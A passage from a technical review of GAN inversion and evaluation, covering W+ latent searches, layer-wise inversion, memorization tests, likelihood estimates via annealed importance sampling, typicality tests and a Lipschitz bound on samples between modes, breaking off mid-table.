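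Off-center faces were surprisingly hard to reproduce. When Abdal and colleagues moved a face 140 pixels to the right, the loss rose to 0.782, slightly above the average for cats, and they report that shifted targets can fail to give a valid face. Rotating the face by 90° gave a loss of 0.622 and a blurry but valid face. This makes sense given how $w$ works. It applies the same scale and offset everywhere in a feature map, so it cannot directly move something sideways. Position has to come from patterns already in the early layers, which learned only from centered faces.

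The search also misses good solutions that are known to exist. Abdal and colleagues took a reconstruction, used it as the next target, and repeated this seven times. After the first round, every target was an output of the generator, so a perfect match was possible, but the images still lost detail each time. The errors in the table are therefore upper limits on the smallest error W+ can achieve for these targets.

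### Inverting layers instead of the whole network

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) searched outside the prior for the opposite purpose, to identify what a generator can't produce. This requires a search that reliably finds a match when one exists. On a 15-layer Progressive GAN, direct search over $z$ could not accurately reconstruct even the generator's own images.

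They therefore split the generator into a few early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a remainder $G_f$:

$$G(z) = G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))).$$

They searched for the intermediate features $r$ that go into $G_f$ rather than for $z$. $G_f$ can produce anything $G$ can, because $G$ is just the early layers followed by $G_f$. So if $G_f$ can't render an image from any $r$, then $G$ can't render it from any $z$. The converse does not follow, because $G_f$ may render an image well from features that the early layers would never compute.

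The search begins with a guess at $z$ from an encoder trained one layer at a time. It then optimizes small corrections $\delta_i$ to the output of each early layer, minimizing the image error plus a penalty on the size of the corrections. On 100 images from the generator itself, this recovered the pixels and the intermediate features with an accuracy above 99%. Bau and colleagues conclude that a large remaining difference between a real photograph and its reconstruction probably reflects a limit of the generator.

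Bau and colleagues first looked for objects that the generator produces too rarely, to decide which photographs to invert. A segmentation network labeled every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 object classes. A church generator produced too few people, cars and fences, and a bedroom generator produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, along with several kinds of furniture. When Bau and colleagues inverted photographs containing these objects, the objects were missing from the reconstructions. For a photograph of a church with a large human figure in front, the reconstruction showed the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than a smear in the figure's place. Such an image can look normal, so this failure lowers recall without lowering precision.

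They also gave both generators photographs of unrelated scenes. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and it reconstructed outdoor scenes badly. The church generator recovered more detail from outdoor photographs and made indoor ones look like outdoor scenes. Even for churches, it sometimes kept the large-scale geometry of a building but lost its architectural style.

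These results look quite different from a face generator producing a convincing car. The architecture may be part of the reason, but the penalty must also matter, because it keeps the features close to what the early layers would compute for some $z$. In a bedroom generator, those are features of bedrooms. Abdal and colleagues used no such penalty. How much an output differs from the training images therefore depends on the constraints of the search as well as on the generator, and the tablecloth that became a bed sheet does not prove that $G_f$ could not produce a tablecloth from less restricted features.

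### What a reconstructed cat proves

A successful W+ search shows that the synthesis network can output something close to the target. The full generator may still be unable to do so from any $z$, because the mapping network may never produce the 18 vectors the search found. A successful search is also weak evidence that the generator learned anything about cats.

The architecture alone can't explain why the search can reconstruct images such as cats. Abdal and colleagues repeated the search on a StyleGAN with random weights, and the reconstructions were poor in both W and W+, even though W+ has 9,216 free inputs. They show this only in pictures, without error figures, but the difference was clear enough for them to conclude that the learned weights are important.

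The control doesn't show what kind of learning was needed. A network trained on faces learns to draw edges, shading, hair and smooth surfaces, which could be enough to draw fur or car paint without any knowledge of cats or cars. A better control would be a generator trained on equally clean, aligned images of things that don't resemble animals.

Abdal and colleagues ran another test that comes fairly close to that. They ran the search on StyleGANs trained on cars, cats and bedrooms from LSUN, a large collection of photographs, and all of them reconstructed images worse than the face generator did. If knowledge of cats mattered most, the cat generator should have had an advantage on cats, but they report none. They attribute the worse reconstructions to the quality of the training photographs, which vary much more in scale and pose than those in FFHQ.

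These generators also make smaller images, so they have fewer layers. By Xia and colleagues' formula, a StyleGAN for images $R$ pixels wide has $2\log_2 R - 2$ layers, so the 256-pixel cat generator has 14 layers and 7,168 numbers in W+. It still has about twelve times as many numbers per pixel as the face generator, so a shortage of numbers to adjust is an unlikely explanation.

The most direct evidence that the generator has not learned what cats look like comes from interpolating between reconstructions. Abdal and colleagues generated images from $\lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda)w_2$ for two codes $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Every step between two human faces was a good face. The intermediate images degraded when the endpoints were two non-face images, even of the same class, and they showed outlines of human faces when the endpoints came from different non-face classes.

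Abdal and colleagues suggest that the early layers still generate a face, and the late layers alter it until it is unrecognizable. Mixing codes supports this. When they kept the first nine vectors of one image's code and took the last nine from another's, colors and textures transferred well, but the structure of non-face images did not survive. If the early layers had held the structure of a painting or a car, it should have survived.

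The loss may also supply some of what looks like the generator's knowledge. VGG-16 learned from ImageNet, which contains many cats, dogs and cars. At every step, its features direct the search toward reducing the differences that matter for recognizing the target. Without them, the search produced only the general colors. The generator has to provide suitable textures, but the information about what a cat looks like comes from the target and the classifier.

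Results on damaged faces support the same conclusion. When Abdal and colleagues erased the nose from a portrait, the search reproduced the face without a nose and hardly changed the eyes and mouth. A generator trained only on faces can therefore produce an incomplete face when the search runs in W+. Overall, the evidence favors the explanation that the layers are flexible and learned from faces how to render images more generally. Abdal and colleagues conclude that only the face reconstructions are semantically meaningful.

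### Distance from the average code as a warning sign

Ordinary faces stay near the average code and other images end up far from it, so the distance could help flag suspicious inputs. In the published figures, an intact portrait ended at a distance of 29, portraits with erased features at 35 to 40, and shifted, resized or rotated faces at 38 to 49, while the non-face classes averaged 71 or more.

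The averages come from very few images, and Abdal and colleagues don't report the spread within each class or the distances of ordinary random samples. Anyone setting a threshold would need the distances of ordinary samples to estimate the rate of false alarms, and owners of a generator can measure these themselves. Because an ordinary sample repeats one vector 18 times, its distance in W+ is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ times the distance of the single vector in W.

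The distance also doesn't measure how much a target resembles a face. Abdal and colleagues chose paintings because they share the overall structure of human faces, and cars because they don't, yet the paintings ended up farther away than the cars. The distances follow the same order as the final losses, so they may mostly reflect how hard an image is to reproduce.

If inputs should come only from normal sampling, a simpler check is whether all 18 vectors are the same. This would reject every code from a W+ search, including those of ordinary portraits. The distance is useful where people legitimately submit such codes to edit photographs, but it would not stop someone who added a distance penalty to the search. None of these experiments tested how good an image of a cat could be at a distance of 40.

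### Faithful reconstruction against editability

A code that reproduces a portrait perfectly is useless for photo editing if the next adjustment ruins the image. Editability is how well a recovered code responds to changes that work on ordinary samples, such as adding a smile. It is also a practical test of whether the code still relates to image features the way codes did in training.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, tried to keep the search among codes that pass this test. They first train an encoder $E$ on real photographs. The frozen generator turns each guess back into an image, and the encoder has to make that image match the photograph and also convince a discriminator. The search for an individual image then starts from the encoder's guess and adds the penalty

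$$\lambda_{\text{dom}}\,\lVert z - E(G(z))\rVert_2,$$

where $z$ stands for whichever code the search adjusts. The penalty is small when the encoder, given the generated image, returns the same code. An encoder trained on faces has never learned the strange codes that draw a bedroom, so those codes incur a high penalty.

Zhu and colleagues gave a face generator a cat and a bedroom as targets. The unrestricted search of Abdal and colleagues reproduced both, but with the new penalty the outline of a face remained visible in each picture. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage because a face generator has learned nothing about bedrooms, and they describe the closer matches from the unrestricted search as over-fitting.

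The journal version, *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), reports that the in-domain search reconstructed photographs less accurately than the unrestricted search but gave better results after editing. On 5,000 face photographs, the mean squared error was 0.053 for the in-domain search and 0.026 for the unrestricted one. After edits, FID (lower is better) was 17.4 for the in-domain codes and 31.6 for the unrestricted ones. For images generated halfway between two codes, it was 46.6 and 77.5.

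Zhu and colleagues then showed that adding more adjustable inputs made reconstructions more accurate but interpolated images worse. StyleGAN normally adds random noise to its feature maps, which varies small details such as individual hairs. They let an encoder supply these noise values instead, starting with the coarsest layers. With encoder-supplied noise in only the first of seven blocks of layers, the reconstruction error was 0.068 and the FID of interpolated images was 41.9. With it in all seven, the error fell to 0.00038 and the FID rose to 58.3.

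At that point the encoder was choosing 181,920 numbers to reproduce an image with 196,608 values. With that many, almost any network that passes its inputs through to the output could do well. A near-perfect reconstruction is therefore evidence about the generator only if the search chose far fewer numbers than the image has values, and researchers who report a low error should always state how many it chose.

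*GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (Kang, Kim and Cho, 2021) presents a method for inverting photographs that don't line up with the training images. It calls these photographs "out-of-range", which is narrower than lying outside the generator's range. The method gives the search more freedom by replacing the vectors for the early layers with a feature map of 8×8 or 16×16 positions, and it keeps separate vectors for the later layers. Shifting the feature map shifts the face, which changing the vectors can't do directly. A penalty keeps the map close to an encoder's estimate.

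Kang and colleagues tested this on 50 portraits with StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor. When they moved the portraits by 150 pixels, the PSNR of the unrestricted W+ search fell from 25.6 to 23.9 dB, while that of their 16×16 version stayed at about 26.4 dB. The W+ search worked better on shifted faces than the 2019 examples suggest, although its codes remained hard to edit. With the larger 16×16 feature map, a user can still make the face older but can no longer turn the head, because the map has replaced the vectors that control pose. They also acknowledge that the method fails on images too different from the training set.

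A later approach uses the generator for only part of the image. In *Out-of-domain GAN inversion via Invertibility Decomposition for Photo-Realistic Human Face Manipulation*, Yang, Xu and Chen (2022) train a network to mark the parts of a photograph that the generator handles badly, such as hats, earrings and backgrounds. Their method copies those parts from the original and generates the rest, warping the generated features slightly so that the two fit together. On 1,000 portraits, it reached a PSNR of 27.1 dB, compared with 20.3 dB for the encoder they started with.

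Much of that gain comes from pixels the generator didn't make, so the higher score isn't evidence that the generator has a wider range. The mask covered about 24% of the image on average, but this doesn't measure how much lies beyond the generator's range, because Yang and colleagues set a target area of 25% to 30% during training. When they relaxed that target, the mask spread over almost everything except the eyes and mouth, which lowered the error further and left little to edit.

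The conflict also appears in newer generators, where people search over starting noise instead of StyleGAN codes. Unrestricted searches also degraded the images in the 2025 FLUX experiments and the 2026 *InpaintSLat* work described earlier. Users of these models, too, should check a good score on the search objective against something the search did not optimize.

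## Whether distance or likelihood under the generator identifies its own training data

If a generator has learned its training data, the training images should lie on or near its range, and images of other things should lie far from it. Many uses of GANs depend on this, including medical screening that treats a scan as abnormal when a generator trained on healthy scans can't reproduce it. The W+ searches seemed to support this assumption, since a face generator reproduced faces more accurately than cats or cars, but they used inputs that ordinary sampling never produces. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested the assumption on newer generators using only inputs from Z. The generators failed both a test based on distance and one based on likelihood.

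### Distance from the range

Friedman and Weiss chose generators with good FIDs, so that poor sample quality couldn't explain a failure. StyleGAN-XL, a larger successor to StyleGAN, scored 1.88 on CIFAR10 and 1.94 on ImageNet. The others were ReACGAN (3.87 on CIFAR10 and 8.19 on ImageNet), BigGAN (8.54 on ImageNet), a BigGAN trained with extra data augmentation (8.7 on CIFAR10), and StyleGAN2-ADA trained on AFHQ animal faces (3.55 for cats and 7.4 for dogs).

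To find the output closest to a target image, they generated about 500 images, picked the one nearest the target and optimized its latent vector for 500 to 750 steps. They repeated this about four times per target and kept the best result.

As a control, they ran the same search on images the generator had produced, and it usually recovered them almost exactly. For training images, the error was about ten times as large. The closest output to a photograph of a bird was typically a realistic picture of a different bird. The control suggests that a failure of the search wasn't the main cause of the larger error, but it doesn't rule this out, because an exact match may be easier to find than the best of many imperfect ones.

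If photographs vary in more ways than $z$ has dimensions, the range of even a well-trained generator must miss nearly all of them, so missing the training images isn't in itself a sign of poor learning. It matters more whether the range lies farther from foreign images than from the training images.

Friedman and Weiss tested whether an image's distance from a generator's range could be used to classify images and detect outliers. To classify an image, they inverted it on a separate generator for each class and chose the class whose output came closest. To detect outliers, they flagged images too far from the range, using single-color images and rescaled SVHN house numbers as the outliers. They compared both methods with a nearest-neighbor baseline, which measures the distance to the closest training image. This baseline is equivalent to a generator that can produce only its training images.

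The GANs usually classified images less accurately than the baseline. Most of them were worse than chance at detecting outliers, so the outliers tended to be closer to the range than ordinary images were. Replacing pixel distance with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a trained network, didn't solve the problem. The baseline always beat chance with LPIPS, so the training images contained the information needed to recognize these outliers.

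### What a bird generator does with cars and house numbers

One of the generators was a StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet photographs of blue herons. Many photographs of sports cars had about the same reconstruction error as photographs of birds. The closest output kept the background of the car photograph and removed the car. For house numbers, it kept the main colors and the positions of the digits. For real photographs of birds, it similarly kept the layout but replaced the bird.

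The church generator that Bau and colleagues studied reproduced a scene without the person standing in it. A small distance between a generator's output and a foreign image therefore doesn't mean that the generator can produce the foreign object.

The heron generator reproduced single-color images, and some of the house numbers, better than birds. There is a simple reason to expect this from any generator. Split the target into a coarse layout $c$ and fine detail $d$, and suppose that the generator matches the layout but adds unrelated detail $d'$ of its own. The squared error is then about

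$$\lVert (c+d)-(c+d')\rVert^2 \approx \lVert d\rVert^2+\lVert d'\rVert^2.$$

A plain image has no detail to reproduce, so its error is small as long as the generator can produce a plain patch. An image of a heron among reeds has a lot of detail, and if the generator produces equally sharp but different feathers and reeds, the error is about twice that of a blurred picture. Pixel distance therefore penalizes realistic outputs and favors smooth targets, regardless of what the generator has learned about birds.

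The outlier results are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because single-color images and enlarged house numbers are about as smooth as test images get. The cars are a fairer comparison because they come from the same photo collection as the herons. Distance did not separate them well either.

### Why older generators reproduced foreign images

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier DCGAN experiments, in which generators trained on CIFAR10 reproduced recognizable faces and shoes. For their likelihood test, Friedman and Weiss report an average squared error on training images of 0.018 for StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR10 and 0.008 for BigGAN. The best DCGAN tested by Pasquini and colleagues had an error of 0.0037 on foreign images of the same size, about a fifth of StyleGAN-XL's error on its own training data.

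The length of the latent vector probably explains part of this. Pasquini and colleagues got that result with a vector of 512 numbers, and with 100 the error was 0.0106. Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, found that the vector's length mattered more than the type of GAN. They measured how much information the latent vector must carry to reproduce an image within a given error. On MNIST and CIFAR10, different GANs with latent vectors of the same length gave nearly identical curves of information against error.

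Many of the foreign images were also easier to match than CIFAR10 photographs, because they showed handwritten characters or shoes on plain backgrounds.

A better generator may also leave the search fewer ways to lower the error. StyleGAN-XL's closest outputs were realistic images, so the search was in effect choosing among realistic images, none of which matched the target in detail. A cruder generator may produce more of the blurred or in-between images that reduce the error. Inverting the same targets on both kinds of generator, with latent vectors of equal length, would test this.

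The older DCGANs could also fail to reproduce their own training images. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) inverted a DCGAN trained on CIFAR10. Its median error was 0.229 on training images and 0.0013 on images it had generated itself. A generator can therefore reproduce foreign images recognizably and still fail on training images, as one would expect if it captures layout and color better than exact content.

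### Training images against held-out images

Webster and colleagues tested whether generators memorize their training sets. If they do, inversion should recover training images more accurately than new images of the same kind. The researchers compared the recovery errors for the two groups of images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and counted a p-value below 1% as evidence of memorization.

For comparison, they trained models by Generative Latent Optimization (GLO), which uses no discriminator. GLO pairs each training image with a fixed random latent vector and trains the generator to reproduce the image from it. This makes memorization more likely when the training set is small. The table below shows some of their median errors.

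| Generator | Training data | Error on training images | Error on held-out images | Error on own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 faces | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.0037 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 faces | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.0178 |
| GLO | 128 faces | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 0.0001 |
| GLO | 8,192 faces | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 |
| GLO | 26,000 faces | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
| DCGAN | CIFAR10 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.0013 |
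| DCGAN | LSUN bedrooms | 0.0706 | 0.0710 | 0.0703 |

None of the GANs showed a detectable difference between training and held-out images. GLO memorized small training sets, but this was no longer detectable with 26,000 faces. FID did not detect the memorization, since it hardly changed when the researchers compared GLO's outputs with held-out images instead of training images.

Webster and colleagues conclude that the GANs generalize well. This is right in the sense that the errors were similar for training images and new ones, but they were often large for both. When Progressive GAN reconstructed a face from its training set, the result had similar features and pose but looked like a different person. The researchers note that this could be useful when the training faces are private.

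Webster and colleagues' search was also less reliable than they suggest. They write that every network appeared able to recover its own outputs exactly, but the bedroom DCGAN's error on its own outputs was almost the same as on real photographs. For that generator, the test couldn't have detected memorization. Progressive GAN's error on its own outputs was more than half its error on training images. They say that more steps and several random starts improve the results, but they left these out to save computation.

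They also inverted distorted images. For faces, distance helped distinguish these from training images: Progressive GAN's median error was 0.0331 on training images and 0.0465 on distorted ones. For photographs of towers, however, a DCGAN had a lower error on distorted images (0.0731) than on training images (0.0796). A distance threshold that works for one generator and one kind of fault may therefore fail for another.

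### From distance to likelihood

Distance from a generator's range is a flawed measure of what the generator has learned, because it ignores how often the generator produces each output. Two images can be equally far from the range even if one is near many probable outputs and the other is near only a few improbable ones. Friedman and Weiss therefore also estimated likelihoods, which account for this difference.

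A GAN has no usable likelihood of its own. Its outputs lie on a thin surface, so the density at any given image is either zero or infinite. The standard remedy is to pretend that the generator adds random Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel. The likelihood of an image $x$ is then

$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz, \qquad p(x\mid z)=\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\,G(z),\,\sigma^2 I\right).$$

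The integral is large when many probable latent vectors give outputs close to $x$. Friedman and Weiss set $\sigma^2$ to the average reconstruction error on training images, the value that gives those images the highest likelihood.

In principle, one could estimate the integral by drawing many latent vectors from the prior and averaging $p(x\mid z)$. In practice, almost no random vector gives an output near a particular image, so nearly every term is close to zero. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) avoids this by moving gradually from the prior to the latent vectors that explain the image. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, applied it to GANs. It works as follows:

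1. Draw $z$ from the prior and give it a weight of 1. Set a number $\beta$, which controls how much the image matters, to 0.
2. Raise $\beta$ slightly, from $\beta_{t-1}$ to $\beta_t$, and multiply the weight by $p(x\mid z)^{\beta_t-\beta_{t-1}}$.
3. Move $z$ with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random search guided by gradients, in a way that leaves the distribution proportional to $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)^{\beta_t}$ unchanged.
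4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\beta$ reaches 1, then average the final weights of several independent chains.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, but its logarithm tends to underestimate $\log p(x)$. The probability that the logarithm exceeds $\log p(x)$ by more than $b$ nats (units of natural logarithm) is below $e^{-b}$, so the method gives a lower bound that rarely exceeds the true value by much.

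The lower bound can be loose if the chains are too short. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 steps and 16 chains. To check the accuracy, they also ran the procedure in reverse on generated images, whose true latent vectors they knew, which gives an upper bound. The two bounds differed by about 1 nat or less for most of their networks and by about 10 nats for the larger GAN.

Friedman and Weiss used only 500 steps and 4 chains to save computation. They report that the estimate had stopped changing by then for most of the CIFAR10 test images they checked. A stable estimate is weaker evidence than an upper bound, since all the chains might settle in the same poor region. But a loose lower bound can only make an image look less likely than it is, so it might explain a low score for birds but not a high score for house numbers.

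### How much of the likelihood comes from the noise

The table below shows the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one color value of one pixel. Lower is better, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible values would score 8. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives exact likelihoods. DDPM++ and VDM are diffusion models.

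| Model | Data | Bits per dimension | Cost of the noise alone | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | CIFAR10 | 6.68 | 6.56 | 8.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR10 | 7.27 | 7.15 | 1.88 |
| Glow | CIFAR10 | 3.35 | – | see below |
| DDPM++ | CIFAR10 | 2.99 | – | 2.92 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 7.59 | 6.86 | 8.54 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 7.29 | 7.26 | 1.94 |
| Glow | ImageNet | 3.81 | – | – |
| VDM | ImageNet | 3.40 | – | – |
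| StyleGAN2-ADA | AFHQ | 7.75 | 7.19 | 3.55 |

Friedman and Weiss list an FID of 3.35 for Glow on CIFAR10. This is probably a copying error, because it equals Glow's bits per dimension, and they say elsewhere that models of this kind have much worse FIDs than modern GANs.

They conclude that GANs are poor density estimators even when their FID is better than that of other models. But the column for the noise, which is calculated here from their published variances, suggests a simpler reading. If the average squared error equals $\sigma^2$, Gaussian noise costs

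$$8+\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

bits per dimension, where the 8 converts pixel values between 0 and 1 to 256 levels. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 34 levels and costs 7.15 of the 7.27 bits. It accounts for at least 90% of the total for every GAN in the table.

The GANs' scores therefore mostly reflect their reconstruction errors. Glow has no such noise term and can use the close relationship between neighboring pixels. Comparing the two families mainly shows that GANs don't predict exact pixel values, which they weren't trained to do.

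Huang and colleagues object that the choice of Gaussian noise is "rather arbitrary" and that likelihoods often reflect fine pixel detail more than high-level structure. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) adds that Gaussian noise may be unsuitable in high dimensions, and derives likelihoods from a probability model tied to the training objective of one type of GAN.

Still, the noise model can't fully explain the GANs' low likelihoods. Wu and colleagues compared GANs with variational autoencoders (VAEs) on handwritten digits, using the same generator architecture and kind of noise for both. With 50 latent dimensions, the GAN's log-likelihood was 627 nats and the VAE's was 991. Choosing the best noise level separately for each image raised the GANs' log-likelihoods by only 52 to 91 nats.

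They also looked at which images the GANs missed. The GAN with 10 latent numbers reconstructed many training images of the digit 2 as a 1, 4, 7, 8 or 9. Its random samples looked as good as those of the GAN with 50, although the two GANs' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. Here too, the samples looked good even though the GAN missed training images, this time in a study with much longer chains and a check on the estimates.

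### Why smooth images get high likelihoods

The StyleGAN-XL trained on herons gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers and single-color images than to new photographs of herons. Among the heron pictures, those with large flat areas and low contrast had higher likelihoods. Friedman and Weiss measured the relative variation in brightness within 8×8-pixel patches and found that likelihood fell as this variation rose.

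Other generative models show the same reversal. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, when trained on CIFAR10, needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers. When trained on pictures of clothing, it needed 2.96 bits per dimension for new ones and 1.83 for handwritten digits. PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a VAE behaved the same way. The paper left out GANs because there was no settled way to evaluate their likelihoods.

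Because Glow's likelihoods are exact, added noise or loose bounds can't fully explain the reversal. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced it to the variance of the pixel values. Write $p^*$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the foreign one, and suppose that both have the same mean $x_0$. To a second-order approximation, the difference in average log-likelihood is

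$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,\left(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*}\right)\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two sets of images. For a simplified version of Glow, the log-likelihood curves downward from $x_0$, so the set with the smaller variance gets the higher score. House numbers have roughly the same average color as CIFAR10 but vary less in all three color channels. The researchers say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR10.

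This explains why the reversal goes only one way. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR10 images than to house numbers. The explanation also implies that lowering an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, which the experiments confirmed. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR10 model.

The approximation is crude, and the proof covers only the simplified Glow. The explanation is more direct for a GAN with added noise, where any detail the generator misses adds to the squared error and lowers the likelihood. In both cases the score depends heavily on how much fine detail an image contains. One later method tries to remove this influence by comparing the model's likelihood with that of a second model, which is trained on perturbed versions of the data and captures the background statistics.

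### Typical sets

A foreign image can also have a high likelihood under a model that has learned its data perfectly. The density of the 512-dimensional Gaussian prior, for example, is $e^{256}$ times as high at the origin as at a typical draw on the shell, yet random draws practically never land near the origin.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether the likelihood is ordinary instead of whether it is high. A batch of $N$ images belongs to the model's typical set if

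$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)-H\right|\le\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the model's own draws. For a single vector from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian, the left-hand side works out as $\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\lVert x\rVert^2-512\right|$. It is zero on the shell and 256 at the origin. Ordinary draws differ from the average by about 16, so the test rejects the origin for being too likely.

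In practice, Nalisnick and colleagues estimated $H$ from the training images. This detected outliers much better than estimating it from the model's samples. They set $\epsilon$ by repeatedly drawing batches from a held-out set. With Glow trained on CIFAR10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while rejecting about 1% of CIFAR10 batches.

The test failed when two kinds of image had similar likelihoods. Under a Glow model trained on faces, CIFAR10 images had almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letter images. An ordinary likelihood is therefore not enough to show that an image belongs to the training distribution.

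Friedman and Weiss instead estimated $H$ from images the GAN had generated and used the test to check whether the training images were typical of the model. They chose $\epsilon$ so that 95% of batches of 50 generated images would pass. For every GAN they studied, the average likelihood of the training images fell outside the allowed interval, and images of house numbers sometimes came closer to the interval than the training images did.

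This seems like the strongest result in the study, since it allows for typical images not having the highest density. But it may follow almost automatically from the choice of noise. The model whose likelihood Friedman and Weiss computed adds noise to every output, so its typical images are noisy. They describe scoring images generated by the GAN and do not mention adding noise to them.

If the researchers scored clean generated images, those images had almost no squared error. The training images had an average squared error of about $\sigma^2$, because the researchers chose $\sigma^2$ to match it. This difference alone would separate the two groups by about half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension, or about 1,500 nats for a CIFAR10 image. The training images would then fail the test because the generator can't reproduce them exactly, which the inversion experiment had already shown.

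A fairer test would add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the generated images before scoring them. The averages would then be much closer, and any remaining difference would be new evidence about the distribution the generator learned.

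## Why ordinary sampling produces outputs that fall between kinds of data

Inversion and likelihood tests measure how well a generator accounts for a given image. They don't show how often the generator produces bad outputs from latent vectors drawn from the prior. There is a mathematical minimum on how often it produces one kind of bad output, an image that falls between separate modes, such as a digit that is partly a 0 and partly a 6.

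### Why a continuous generator can't skip the gap

Khayatkhoei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bird and a cat. Suppose the generator produces the bird from $z_1$ and the cat from $z_2$. The prior's support is connected, so a path of allowed inputs links $z_1$ to $z_2$. Because the generator is continuous, the picture changes gradually along that path. If no chain of realistic images links birds to cats, some picture along the path is neither a bird nor a cat.

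Random sampling has some chance of producing a picture in the gap between kinds of data, as Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk prove in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020). A single path through the latent space has probability zero, but where a path leads into the gap, nearby latent vectors do too.

That chance can be tiny, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the generator stretched distances in the gap by a factor of about 2,000. Khayatkhoei and colleagues point out that stable training methods discourage such steep functions by design. They also argue that if the generator can't match the support of the data, training may never settle, so the generator's outputs may keep oscillating near the data.

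### How many samples must land in the gap

The minimum depends on how steep the generator is. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two latent vectors:

$$\lVert G(z)-G(z')\rVert \le L\,\lVert z-z'\rVert.$$

Suppose two modes lie a distance $D$ apart, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sets of latent vectors that the generator maps into them. Any vector in $A_1$ and any vector in $A_2$ have outputs at least $D$ apart, so the vectors are at least $D/L$ apart. The region that separates $A_1$ from $A_2$ is then at least $D/L$ wide, and every vector in it produces an output outside both modes.

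The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest probability this region can have. Among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance. So if a set has probability $p$, the points within distance $r$ of it have probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

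Write $\alpha$ for the precision, which here is the share of outputs that fall inside the modes. If the generator samples both modes equally, $A_1$ and $A_2$ each have probability $\alpha/2$. Expand both sets by $D/2L$. They still don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1:

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)+\tfrac{D}{2L}\right)\le 1.$$

Because $\Phi(0)=1/2$, the expression inside the outer $\Phi$ can't be positive. Rearranging gives the minimum share of samples in the gap:

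$$1-\alpha \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{D}{2L}\right)-1.$$

The minimum share is about 38% for $D/L=1$ and 8% for $D/L=0.2$. To keep the share below 1%, $L$ must be at least 40 times $D$. The number of latent dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer latent vector doesn't lower the minimum.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, published this result in a slightly weaker form:

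$$\alpha+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)^2/2}\le 1.$$

For $D/L=1$, it guarantees that 36% of samples fall in the gap instead of 38%. The paper also gives a simplified version for precisions of 75% or more, which appears to be missing a square root. For $D/L=0.2$, this version guarantees only 0.8% instead of 8%.

The formula changes if the generator samples the modes unequally. Suppose that $D/L=1$ and that 1% of samples reach a rare mode. By the same inequality, at least 9.2% of samples must lie in the rare mode or closer to it than the other mode is, so at least 8.2% fall in the gap. The generator then produces at least eight bad outputs for every good one from the rare mode. Dropping the rare mode avoids these bad outputs, which is the trade-off between coverage and quality that Khayatkhoei and colleagues described.

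### More than two modes

Real datasets usually have more than two kinds of object. With $M$ modes, each at least $D$ from the others and each receiving an equal share of the samples, expanding every latent region by $D/2L$ gives

$$1-\alpha\;\ge\;1-M\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\right)-\tfrac{D}{2L}\right).$$

| Number of modes | Minimum share outside the modes, $D/L=1$ | Minimum share outside the modes, $D/L=0.2$ |
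|---|---|---|
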